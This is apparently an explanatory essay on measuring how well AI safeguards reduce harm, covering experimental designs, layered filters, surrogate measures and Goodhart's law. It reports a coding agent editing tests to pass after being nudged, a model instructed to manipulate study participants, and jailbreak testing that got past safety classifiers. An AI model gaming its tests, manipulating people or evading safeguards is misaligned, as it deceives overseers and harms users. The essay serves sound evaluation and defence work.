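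The company can randomise by conversation or by account. If it randomises by conversation, a fraudster who meets the filter can open a new conversation and have an even chance of avoiding the filter. Randomising by account is better, but it needs a larger sample because conversations from the same person resemble one another.

Even then, users can move between the two groups, which biases the result. In the scam example, suppose each group contains 1,000 fraudsters who each want one message. The filter blocks 500 in its group, and 100 of these switch to a second account that happens to be in the unfiltered group. Counting by account gives 500 successes with the filter and 1,100 without it, an apparent reduction of about 55%. Counting each fraudster in the group of their original account gives 600 and 1,000, a reduction of 40%. The true reduction from filtering everyone would be 50%, because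 those 100 people would have no unfiltered account to switch to.

Statisticians call this interference between arms, because one group's treatment affects the other group's results. A company can reduce interference by linking accounts that share a phone number or payment card and assigning them to the same group, but it can't easily stop people in one group from telling people in the other which requests work.

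### When withholding a safeguard is unacceptable

Random assignment deliberately leaves some people without the safeguard, which is hard to justify when the harm is grave and there is good reason to think the safeguard helps. A company shouldn't turn off helpline referrals for half the users who say they are about to kill themselves. With a scam filter, many of the people at risk aren't users, and someone who receives a fake bank message never agreed to be in an experiment.

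Researchers studying social media have faced the same difficulty. *Outer Limits* (2026) notes that experiments on live platforms can affect people who did not consent, and cites an unauthorised one that posted undisclosed AI-written comments on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. An earlier study of the same forum, *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), did not randomise which comments moderators removed, partly for ethical reasons and partly because random removals would have disrupted a community that worked well.

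A company can often compare two safeguards instead of comparing one with nothing. For example, it could give everyone in distress a helpline number and randomly vary the wording around it. The company would learn which wording works better, but not how much the referral itself helps.

Another option is a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below the threshold at which a filter acts. If a filter blocks every answer with a risk score above 0.80, answers scoring 0.79 and 0.81 are probably very similar, but the filter blocks only those scoring 0.81. The difference in what users do next is an estimate of the effect of a block. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) applied a version of this design to more than 412 million Facebook comments to estimate the effects of hiding and deleting them. The company doesn't have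 to withhold anything it would otherwise have provided. However, the estimate applies to borderline cases, and blocking an obvious scam request might have a quite different effect.

### Stage the rollout

Companies often introduce a safeguard to some users before others for technical reasons. An evaluator can then use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among users who don't yet have the safeguard from the change among those who do.

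Suppose group A gets the scam filter in March and group B will get it in June. The company also releases a new model to everyone in March. Scam text falls from 2.0 to 1.0 per 1,000 conversations in group A and from 2.0 to 1.6 in group B. The estimated effect of the filter is

(1.0 − 2.0) − (1.6 − 2.0) = −1.0 + 0.4 = −0.6 per 1,000 conversations

The calculation removes the effect of the new model because both groups received it. It assumes that, without the filter, group A's rate would have changed by the same amount as group B's. The evaluator can check whether the two rates moved together in earlier months, but can't observe what would have happened to group A in March without the filter. If a new scam would have raised group A's rate by 0.3 without affecting group B, the filter prevented 0.9, and the estimate of 0.6 is too low. The estimate can also be too high if a company starts with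 the group that has had the worst few months, since that group's rate would probably have fallen anyway.

The method is less clear when the groups start at different levels. Suppose group A, which has the filter, falls from 2.0 to 1.0, and group B, which doesn't, starts at 1.0. If the new model alone cuts scam text by a fifth in both groups, group B falls by only 0.2, and subtracting that from group A's fall gives a filter effect of 0.8. Comparing percentages gives the correct effect of 0.6, because group A would have fallen by a fifth to 1.6 without the filter. Subtraction would be correct if the new model removed the same amount from each group. The evaluator should choose between the two methods before seeing the results and explain the choice.

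*Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) used the method on Reddit's "Great Ban", which took effect all at once instead of in stages. It analysed 53 million comments by nearly 34,000 users. After the ban, 15.6% of affected users left Reddit, and those who stayed became 4.1% less toxic overall. That drop is an average, and a small subset of them became markedly more toxic. It also doesn't count anything that the users who left wrote elsewhere.

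### Before and after

Comparing the months before and after a safeguard's introduction requires only the company's usual records, but it is the weakest design because it attributes every change in that period to the safeguard. It is most useful when the effect is large and immediate, and the company changed nothing else in the week it introduced the safeguard.

Tests of successive safeguards have the same weakness if testers, models or questions change between them. Cunningham and colleagues reported results for four generations of Anthropic's classifiers, which testers tried to get past to obtain detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives.

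| System | Model it protected | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

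The rate of vulnerabilities fell by almost three quarters from the previous generation to the production system. But the protected model also changed, from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4, and Anthropic altered the questions and the payments to testers when it tested the two-stage system. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the change of model made little difference, because the earlier paper had found that a system's strength depends mainly on its classifiers. That is plausible, but a test that kept the model, questions and payments the same would have settled it.

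Chance could also explain the result. If both systems were equally hard to break on each attempt, the 14 vulnerabilities found across them would split at least this favourably for the production system about 15% of the time. The result also depends on who did the testing. Nobody in the paid programme found an attack that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions in detail, but expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks.

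In a like-for-like comparison using the paper's own figures, the false refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% for the previous generation to 0.05%. The paper also compares the new rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, which suggests a fall of 87%, but that earlier figure came from a different version of the classifiers and a much smaller sample of traffic. The smaller improvement is still useful, especially as the production system needs only 3.5% of the computing power that the previous generation's classifiers used.

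### Randomise each decision

Some safeguards act on the same person many times. A chatbot might suggest a helpline on several evenings in a month, and whether the suggestion helps may depend on the moment. A micro-randomised trial randomly assigns each person again at every decision point and measures a proximal outcome soon afterwards.

Health researchers developed the design for phone apps. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes HeartSteps V1, a 42-day trial of an app that encouraged 37 adults to take short walks. Up to five times a day, the app decided at random whether to send a suggestion. If everyone had been available every time, the trial would have produced 7,770 randomised decisions from only 37 people. *Personalizing digital mental health* describes a 60-day trial of supportive text messages in which researchers randomised the type of message and the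 time of day, and asked people to rate their mood three hours later.

An ordinary trial would compare people who had the whole programme with people who didn't, usually on a more distant outcome such as their health after six months. That comparison can show whether the programme works, but it gives little information about which messages helped or when. The repeated assignments let researchers find that out.

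They can also exclude situations where randomising would be unsafe. *MCMTC* gives the example of a trial design in which people who are trying not to smoke may receive a prompt when they report an urge, and the outcome is whether they lapse in the next three hours. The app never prompts anyone who is driving. A chatbot trial could likewise randomise only the wording of referrals for milder distress, and always give users in immediate danger the chatbot's fullest response. The outcome might be whether the user opens the helpline link within an hour.

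But earlier decisions can influence later ones. Someone who has seen five referrals this week may ignore the sixth. If the trial sends referrals half the time, it measures the effect of one more referral on people who already get them half the time. The effect could be smaller for people who always get them. The design also works poorly for a scam filter, because a blocked fraudster can ask again a minute later and may get through.

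### Interventions within an AI agent's run

AI agents also present many decision points within one task. A customer-service agent may look up an account, check an order and cancel it, and a second system could review any of those actions before it takes effect. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) randomised reviews at each such point and, unlike most micro-randomised trials, measured the outcome of the whole run, such as whether the agent completed the customer's request correctly. This matters because a review that improves one action can still spoil the task later.

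The same data can answer three different questions. For reviews of order cancellations, they are:

- What does reviewing this cancellation do to the final outcome, if later actions continue to get reviews at random?
- What does it do if no later action gets a review?
- How much better is a policy of reviewing every cancellation, and nothing else, than a policy of never reviewing?

A coin toss decided whether the cancellation was reviewed, so the evaluator can answer the first question by comparing runs with the review and runs without it. The other two questions concern sequences of decisions that few runs follow, so Sawarni and colleagues estimate the answers with a statistical model whose assumptions could be wrong. Adding up the effects of single reviews wouldn't give the effect of the policy, because one review can change which actions the agent proposes next.

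They checked the model's estimates in a simulated shop. For nine review policies, they compared estimates from 2,280 randomised runs with the results of carrying out each policy in 456 further runs. Both methods found a benefit for all nine, and for eight the direct result fell within the model's confidence interval.

Averages often hid where a safeguard helped. With an agent built on Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing every request to read data had an effect close to zero, but reviewing requests for account details helped. In a simulated phone, reviewing time and calculation tools raised a GPT-5 nano agent's score by 1.8 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. For a tool in that group that builds timestamps, the gain was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). The timestamp result needs confirmation because the researchers examined 49 groups of tools without adjusting for the number of comparisons,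 so two or three of the 49 intervals could be expected to exclude zero by chance.

The design can also show when an agent is most vulnerable. In a coding evaluation, after some failed attempts, the agent received a message encouraging it to break the rules by editing the tests. The message increased violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failure and by 9.4 points after the fifth, when only one attempt remained, though the confidence intervals overlapped. A company with a limited budget for reviews might therefore concentrate them on the end of a run.

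Sawarni and colleagues assume that one run doesn't affect another, which is reasonable for separate simulations but less so for agents that share a database or deal with the same customers. They also used small models on established benchmarks, and say future work should test frontier agents on harder tasks.

### Divide the credit among layers

All these designs can estimate the combined effect of a set of safeguards, but estimating each layer's effect is harder because several layers may be able to stop the same request. Sharma and colleagues added layers one at a time and measured the share of test attacks that succeeded. It was about 16% with no safeguards, 14% with refusal training, 2% after they added a classifier on requests, and 0.5% after they added another on answers.

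The classifier on requests removed 12 points and the one on answers removed 1.5, but the one on answers could act only on what the other layers had left. It removed three quarters of that, and if Anthropic had added it first, it might have removed most of the 14% alone. The difference in points therefore doesn't show that the classifier on requests is eight times as valuable.

The overlap depends on whether the layers fail on the same requests. If one layer lets through a share p₁ of harmful requests and another lets through p₂, the share that passes both is

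p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Suppose two scam filters let through 20% and 30%. If their failures are independent, ρ is zero and 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of requests pass both. If the correlation is 0.4, the share is

0.06 + 0.4 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.183 ≈ 0.13

or 13%, more than twice as much. The worst case is 20%, when everything that passes the stronger filter also passes the weaker one.

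At a correlation of 0.4, both filters would catch about 63 of every 100 harmful requests. Only the stronger filter would catch another 17, only the weaker one would catch 7, and 13 would pass both. The weaker filter therefore catches 70 in total, but switching it off would let through only 7 more. A company deciding whether to keep paying for that filter needs the second number, which it can find by running the same test with that filter off and the others on.

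### A guardrail's share of the refusals

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, show how much credit a guardrail can receive for work that the model does. They placed a filter in front of two open-weight models. When the filter blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never answers, so each refusal comes from either the filter or the model. The filter's share is

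guard / (guard + model)

where the two terms are the numbers of refusals from each. The share changed dramatically with what the filter could read:

| What the filter read | Refusals by the filter, per 100 requests | Refusals by the model | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the harmful content | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
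| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

Only the first two situations can occur in real use. The third arises when evaluators give the filter the original request from their test set, which a real attacker would never supply. Zhang and colleagues found that widely used testing code makes this easy to do by accident, although they didn't find any published results that this mistake had inflated.

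The share is of refusals, not of harm prevented, because the model would have refused some of the requests the filter blocked. In one of the tests with disguised requests, the filter blocked 28 of 100, but successful attacks fell only from 57 to 48. Across the four combinations of model and disguise, the filter reduced attack success by 9 to 20 percentage points, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant. When the filter could read the plain request, the apparent reduction was 38 to 59 points.

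Even so, a low share is a useful warning. In another test, one system refused 100 of 100 requests and another refused 91, so their safety looked similar. The filter produced 99 of the refusals in the first system and none in the second, where the model itself made all 91. When Zhang and colleagues put the filters in front of a more compliant model, attacks succeeded 2% of the time with the filter that could read the requests, and 59% and 61% of the time with two filters that couldn't, about the same as with no filter.

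### Whether layers fail together

The correlation formula applies when two layers see exactly the same request. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that researchers often measure something else and put it into the formula. They distinguish three estimands:

- **Shared vulnerability to the same goals:** whether an attacker who tailors each attack to one layer can reach the same harmful goals past both.
- **Failure on the same input:** whether both layers let through the same prompt. This is the quantity in the formula.
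- **What passes the assembled system:** how often an attacker succeeds against all the layers working together.

They tested seven safeguards on two small open-weight models, using 100 harmful goals. The results below are for Vicuna-7B, which was worse at refusing than the other model.

The experiment gave no evidence that any two safeguards shared a particular weakness. Leaving out pairs that included the guard model (a separate language model that screens requests and answers), the correlations in vulnerability between safeguards ran from 0.49 to 0.65. But two separate runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had an average correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards was distinguishable from that level. Some harmful goals are easier to achieve than others, and accounting for this removed 71% of the average correlation.

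The results for identical inputs need similar care. Two of the safeguards had failures with a correlation of 1 because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts. Four of the seven almost always passed on the model's own answer. Comparing them with the unprotected model showed how rarely they changed its answers, whereas the correlation alone would have suggested a deep shared weakness.

The guard model provided nearly all of the assembled system's protection, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the other six layers without it. Attacks succeeded on 57% of goals, compared with 65% for the strongest single layer. The separate tests had predicted 47%, the share of goals on which attacks succeeded against every layer. Combining the layers therefore helped, but gave less than half the expected improvement. Multiplying the six separate success rates, as if the layers were independent, would predict about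 14%. That figure is far too low, partly because some attacks fail against the model itself, which lowers all six rates, so multiplying them counts the model's own resistance six times.

False refusals were also more common than the separate tests suggested. When the seven layers were tested separately, 60 of 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one layer. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused alone. Two of the layers change the prompt or the instructions that the model receives, and together these changes can cause refusals that neither would cause alone.

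The percentages are weak evidence about commercial systems in 2026, since both models are old and small and the attacks used a single message. The interactions are still a good reason to test the assembled system, and to use more than one kind of attack. The guard model let through only 3% of attempts by one automated method, but another method succeeded 19% of the time with about a thirtieth as many tries.

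## Test whether the measure stands for the harm

A surrogate is a measure that an evaluator uses in place of the outcome that matters, on the claim that an effect on the measure predicts an effect on the outcome. A company uses the rate of usable scam text as a surrogate when it cites that rate to claim that fewer people lose money, and it needs separate evidence for that claim. Medicine has the most developed theory of surrogates and a famous example of one that failed.

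### The CAST trial

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s, doctors had a plausible explanation. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* describes how an extra beat can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping blood. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives. But nobody knew whether treatment reduced the risk of sudden death, as the *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) acknowledged.

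*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that CAST enrolled patients six days to two years after a heart attack if they had at least six extra beats an hour. The researchers first looked for patients in whom at least one drug suppressed 80–90% of the irregular beats, according to 2 Minute Medicine. They then randomly assigned 755 patients to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo. The main comparison therefore included only patients whose irregular beats had responded to treatment.

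The researchers stopped this part of the trial early. After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch (1991). Two-thirds of the deaths were from arrhythmia, the problem the drugs were supposed to prevent. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) gives survival at one year as 90% on the drugs and 95% on placebo. (Some articles quote a 3.6-fold rise in deaths from arrhythmia, which Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, describe as a preliminary finding.)

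Extra heartbeats predicted sudden death well, perhaps because a badly damaged heart causes both, but that didn't make them a good measure of whether a drug helped.

*Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a smaller trial of another heart drug, lorcainide, in which the drug did well on the surrogate although more of the patients taking it died. At week six, 2 of 24 patients on lorcainide had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. The researchers concluded that the drug was effective against arrhythmia, and noted that they hadn't designed the study to evaluate survival. But 9 of the 48 patients who started on lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo. The arrhythmia figures left out 37 of the original 95 patients, who had died or whose results were missing for other reasons. An evaluator would make a similar mistake by grading a chatbot's replies only to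 the users who stayed after a safeguard had driven others away.

### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition of a surrogate. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain that under this definition, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Researchers usually check four conditions, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint* sets out in plain words. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, and read the vertical bar as "given":

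- The treatment affects the outcome: P(T | Z) ≠ P(T)
- The treatment affects the surrogate: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S)
- The surrogate predicts the outcome: P(T | S) ≠ P(T)
- The surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on the outcome: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Prentice wrote his version for the rate at which events occur over time, but the idea is the same. For the scam filter, Z is whether the filter is on, S is whether a request produces usable scam text, and T is whether a victim loses money. The last condition then means that once an evaluator knows whether the fraudster got the text, also knowing whether the filter was on doesn't help predict a loss. Extra heartbeats fail this condition, because patients on the drugs had fewer of them and should have died less often, but died more often.

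*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the last condition a very high and probably unrealistic standard, since few surrogates capture every way in which a treatment affects an outcome. The condition is also hard to verify. Researchers often accept that it is met if the treatment's effect on the outcome is no longer statistically significant after they adjust for the surrogate, but a small trial can easily miss a real effect. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* gives this lack of statistical power as one reason why validating a surrogate in a single trial proved difficult.

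Even a surrogate that meets all four conditions may not be how the treatment affects the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that these conditions ignore common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. Comparing people who happen to have the same surrogate value differs from setting that value by experiment.

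### When the measure improves and the outcome gets worse

In 2007, Chen, Geng and Jia described the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. VanderWeele later explained three ways this can happen.

The treatment may affect the outcome by a path besides the one measured. This probably happened in CAST, where the drugs seem to have caused dangerous heart rhythms while suppressing milder ones. Similarly, a scam filter could increase harm if a blocked fraudster moved to a less guarded tool that wrote more convincing messages.

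The surrogate and the outcome may also share a cause. Suppose persistent fraudsters collect more scam text and steal more money, but could write the messages themselves. Accounts that get more text would then be linked to greater losses, even though blocking the text would not prevent any losses. Any harmful side effect of the filter, however small, would then increase losses.

The third possibility is that the treatment improves the surrogate for people whose outcome doesn't depend on it, and worsens it for people whose outcome does. Suppose a company rewrites its chatbot's crisis response, and 1,000 users in distress see it. Among 900 with mild distress, the share who contact a helpline rises by 10 percentage points, or 90 people, but the call makes no difference to whether they harm themselves. Among 100 in severe distress, the longer message puts some people off and the share falls by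 20 points, or 20 people. If a call would have lowered each of these people's risk of self-harm by 10 points, the company can expect

20 × 0.10 = 2

more cases of self-harm, even though 70 more people contact the helpline. Nothing in the total number of calls would reveal the problem. The company would need separate results for the users at greatest risk.

An evaluator of AI systems can rerun the same conversation with and without the safeguard and look for users whose reply gets worse, whereas a doctor can't give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at the same time. This works only up to the first reply that differs, because a real user would have reacted to that reply and the recorded conversation doesn't include the reaction.

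### When the filter stops the least dangerous texts

A scam filter probably won't increase losses, but it may reduce them much less than the fall in scam text suggests. Suppose that without the filter, fraudsters obtain 100 usable scam texts. Ninety are crude messages that each cause a loss with probability 0.001. The other ten are tailored to a particular victim, with details such as the name of their bank, and each causes a loss with probability 0.05. The expected number of losses is

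90 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.09 + 0.50 = 0.59

The filter stops 50 of the crude texts and none of the tailored ones. That leaves

40 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.04 + 0.50 = 0.54

The count of usable texts has halved, but expected losses have fallen by only about 8.5%. A filter could easily produce this result, because crude scams tend to reuse the same few phrases, while a tailored message may look like ordinary correspondence.

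This measure fails Prentice's last condition. Without the filter, a usable text has an average probability of 0.59 / 100 = 0.0059 of causing a loss. With the filter on, the average is 0.54 / 50 = 0.0108, because a larger share of the remaining texts are tailored. Knowing whether the filter was on therefore helps predict whether a usable text will cause a loss.

The same example shows the weakness of another popular statistic, the proportion of the treatment effect explained, which Freedman and colleagues introduced in 1992. If β is the treatment's effect on the outcome, and β_S is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate, then

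proportion explained = 1 − β_S / β

A perfect surrogate leaves no remaining effect and scores 100%, while a useless one scores 0%. In the example, the filter changes the probability of a loss per request by β = 0.0054 − 0.0059 = −0.0005. For requests that produce a usable text in either condition, the difference is β_S = 0.0108 − 0.0059 = +0.0049. The result is

1 − 0.0049 / (−0.0005) = 10.8

The surrogate appears to explain 1,080% of the effect, and the statistic can also fall below zero, so it isn't a true proportion. Because it divides by the treatment's effect on the outcome, it becomes very imprecise when that effect is small or uncertain, as it usually is for an AI safeguard.

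### Weight the count by severity

The repair is to count each text according to the harm it is likely to cause. If n is the number of texts of a given type that get through, p the probability that one of them causes a loss, and L the average amount lost, then

expected loss = sum over all types of n × p × L

If every loss is the same size, the weighted measure falls from 0.59 to 0.54, as it should. It also meets Prentice's last condition in this example, since a tailored text is equally dangerous with the filter on or off. That result is built into the example, which supplies the correct weights. In practice the weights have to be estimated, and the quality of the measure depends on how accurate those estimates are.

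For a percentage reduction, an evaluator needs only the relative danger of the types. If a tailored text is r times as dangerous as a crude one, stopping 50 crude texts reduces expected losses by 50 / (90 + 10r):

| Danger of a tailored text compared with a crude one | Fall in the count | Fall in expected losses |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 50% |
| 5 times | 50% | 36% |
| 10 times | 50% | 26% |
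| 50 times | 50% | 8.5% |

Even a rough ratio helps. An evaluator who is confident only that tailored texts are between 10 and 50 times as dangerous can still put the filter's benefit between 8.5% and 26%, which rules out 50%.

The amount lost can matter more than the probability of a loss. If a successful crude scam takes $200 and a tailored one takes $5,000, the filter reduces the expected loss from $2,518 to $2,508, or by 0.4%. To reduce it by much more, the filter would have to learn to recognise tailored messages.

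Estimating the weights requires data that link each type of message to what happened to the people who received it. Fraud reports could help if victims attached the message and stated how much they lost, but they would still omit people who ignored it. Researchers can fill part of this gap by sending harmless imitation scams to volunteers and counting how many respond, as in the study of older volunteers that Mai and colleagues cite. Banks may know how much victims lost. If none of these data exist, experts can rank the types, but the evaluator should then show how the result changes across plausible weights, as in the table.

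Weighting also requires sorting the texts by type, and sorting mistakes can undo its benefit. If a judge wrongly labels a tenth of the 90 crude texts as tailored, it adds nine texts to the ten that really are tailored and nearly doubles the apparent danger. The judge's severity labels therefore need the same checks as its harmfulness labels.

### Validation across many trials

One trial gives only one pair of results, an effect on the surrogate and an effect on the outcome, so it can't show whether larger effects on one go with larger effects on the other. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues addressed this in 2000 by combining many trials. In the simplest version, α is a trial's estimated effect on the surrogate, β is its estimated effect on the outcome, and the analyst fits a line across the trials:

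β = a + b × α + error

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in β that α explains. A value near 1 means the treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome well. A separate individual-level R² measures how closely the surrogate and the outcome are associated in individual patients.

A strong association between the measure and the harm among individuals isn't enough to show that one stands for the other, as the example of extra heartbeats illustrates. Weir and Taylor quote the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the UK's health service, as advising that association among patients is not sufficient by itself, particularly when it comes from a single trial.

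Researchers disagree about how high the trial-level R² should be. Germany's health technology institute uses fixed cut-offs, while Weir and Taylor think context should also count. A more practical figure is the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that lets an analyst conclude the outcome improved too.

Suppose that many companies had tested scam filters and measured both scam text and the losses it caused, and that the fitted line was

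fall in losses = 0.4 × fall in scam text − 2 points

with predictions accurate to within about 6 points. A filter that cut scam text by 50% would be expected to cut those losses by 18%, with a range of 12% to 24%. The threshold would be 20%, because 0.4 × 20 − 2 = 6, which is just enough to cover the uncertainty. If a filter cut scam text by only 15%, the company couldn't conclude that it had reduced losses at all.

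Few evaluators of AI safeguards could do this. Each trial would have to measure victims' losses, with the same dilution and noise that made those losses a poor measure. The trials would also need to resemble the new case. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the CAST result to heart conditions outside the trial, often without direct evidence. Likewise, a line fitted to trials of scam filters would be little help in predicting how well crisis responses work, and perhaps not much help with scam filters two years later.

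The alternative is to estimate each link separately. Weir and Taylor describe combining the treatment's effect on the surrogate with what is known about the surrogate's effect on the outcome. For the scam filter, that means measuring how much text it stops and then estimating how many losses that text would have caused. This approach needs far less data on losses, but it assumes that no hidden factor affects both the text and the losses, and that the filter doesn't affect losses in any other important way.

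### Evidence on AI measures

General AI evaluation usually treats surrogates as a question of validity. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) warns that people often take scores on standard tests as a proxy for real-world usefulness without enough evidence for the connection. It lists five kinds of validity, including criterion validity, which is whether a test correlates with a known and validated standard. For a safeguard, that correlation isn't enough. The number of extra heartbeats correlated with sudden death, so it would have looked valid by this criterion.

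Few researchers seem to have checked whether measures of harm correspond to the harm itself. The October 2025 review by Rismani and colleagues found no study that traced a component's measurement to harm that users experienced. Only about 27% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and even fewer came with a discussion of what level should cause concern. None of the papers discussed how to use their measures for long-term monitoring.

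The review may slightly understate the evidence for a link between the measures and harm. The reviewers collected papers that proposed measures, so they could have missed a later study that tested an existing measure against harm.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, comes closer to the test that surrogates need because it measured both what a model did and how people responded. Its nine experiments involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, and rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about it.

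The researchers randomly assigned about a third of the participants to each of three conditions. In the first, participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. In the second, the model had the same hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent facts. In the third, participants read one-sided information cards instead of talking to an AI. Afterwards, participants could act on their view, for example by signing a petition or donating part of their payment. The researchers explained at the end that the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

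A language model measured manipulation by checking each reply for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, and turning people against an out-group. The researchers had validated the model's judgments only on conversations about public policy, so they measured the tactics only in those conversations. The table gives the results for public policy, with percentages for people's responses calculated from the study's counts.

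| Result | Told to manipulate | Given only the goal | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a manipulative tactic | 30.3% | 8.8% | Not applicable |
| People whose existing view became much stronger | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| People who changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| People willing to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| People who chose to donate | 15% | 15% | 12% |

Manipulative replies made up 30.3% of the model's replies when the researchers asked for them and 8.8% when they didn't, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two AI conditions. Both versions of the model had more influence than the cards on every outcome except donations, where the difference wasn't significant. If a safeguard had produced the same drop in manipulative replies, its developer could have reported a 71% reduction with no detectable change in how many people the model influenced.

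The share of people who changed sides differed by about 4 percentage points between the AI conditions, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −2 to +10. The tactics could therefore have changed the minds of up to one person in ten without the study detecting it.

In the health experiments, 55% of people changed their preference when the model was instructed to manipulate them, compared with 41% when it was given only the goal. In both health and finance, existing views also became stronger more often with those instructions. If the instructions increased manipulative tactics there as they did for public policy, the measure and the outcome both rose in those cases. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulation doesn't consistently predict its success, which fits these results better than a claim that the two are unrelated.

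The researchers also looked at individual tactics. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's views, while those that maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information were more likely to. A simple count of tactics gives them all equal weight. But the tactics weren't randomly assigned, and a common cause could explain the pattern. For example, the model may appeal to guilt more when someone is already resisting. The researchers described this analysis as exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

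How well the rate of manipulative replies measures harm depends on the harm in question. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation wrongs people by bypassing their reasoning, even if it fails to persuade them. On that view, the rate measures that harm directly. It is a weak surrogate for the bad decisions that people make as a result of manipulation. The study's outcomes are also surrogates for bad decisions, because a person can change sides for good reasons and no participant bought a real supplement.

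### Optimising against the measure

A measure that predicts harm today may stop predicting it once developers use it as a target, even if no one cheats. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

Take the 100 scam texts again, and suppose that the company is choosing between two versions of its filter. Version A stops half of each type, and version B stops 80 of the crude texts and none of the tailored ones:

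| Filter | Usable texts left | Expected losses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.59 |
| Version A | 50 | 0.295 |
| Version B | 20 | 0.51 |

A company that judges its engineers by the number of usable texts will choose version B, although version A prevents far more losses. The count would be a good guide if every filter were like version A, but selecting for a low count favours filters like version B, because crude texts are the easiest to stop.

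The same pressure can affect the judge. If a company repeatedly adjusts the filter to reduce how many texts its automated judge flags, the filter may become best at stopping what the judge recognises, and a growing share of what gets through will be text the judge misses. Severity weights don't remove this problem, because the company can then improve the score by making tailored messages look crude to the judge.

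Even when the measure is sound, chance can make a filter look better than it is. If a company tests 20 equally good versions of a filter, and each result has a standard error of 3 points, the best result will be about 5.6 points above the versions' true score. Testing the winner again on new requests removes this overestimate.

New requests don't help if the measure counts the wrong thing, so the company also needs a second measure that its developers don't optimise. People could regularly review the texts that get through and grade how dangerous they are, or an occasional study could test how many volunteers respond to them. If the count keeps falling while the remaining texts become more dangerous, the count is becoming a worse surrogate for harm. The company should also re-estimate its severity weights after major changes, since weights based on older scams may not fit those that get past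 the current filter.

### When there is little to validate against

A developer could reasonably object that almost no measure of an AI safeguard would pass these tests. Hardly any data connect a model's answers to later harm, and collecting them could take longer than the model stays in use. Companies that refused to use unvalidated measures would have no way to choose between two filters. A stated mechanism and a set of severity weights may be the best evidence available.

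CAST is a warning against relying on a mechanism, even one as good as the doctors had, but interventions differ in how easily they can have unexpected effects. A heart drug circulates through the body and can affect the heart in several ways. A scam filter only withholds text, so most unexpected effects would have to come from how fraudsters and innocent users react, and an evaluator can list and investigate many of those reactions. A crisis response is more like the drug, since it acts on a vulnerable person and nobody can be sure what they will do next, so it is reasonable to demand more direct evidence for it than for the scam filter.

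The developer can also test part of the path. If volunteers respond to the remaining scam texts as often as they did before the filter, that supports using the count. If they respond much more often, the count needs weights. Neither result validates the whole path to a victim's loss, but both test an assumption that would otherwise be a guess. (Combining such links into an estimate of total harm takes a risk model, with further assumptions.)

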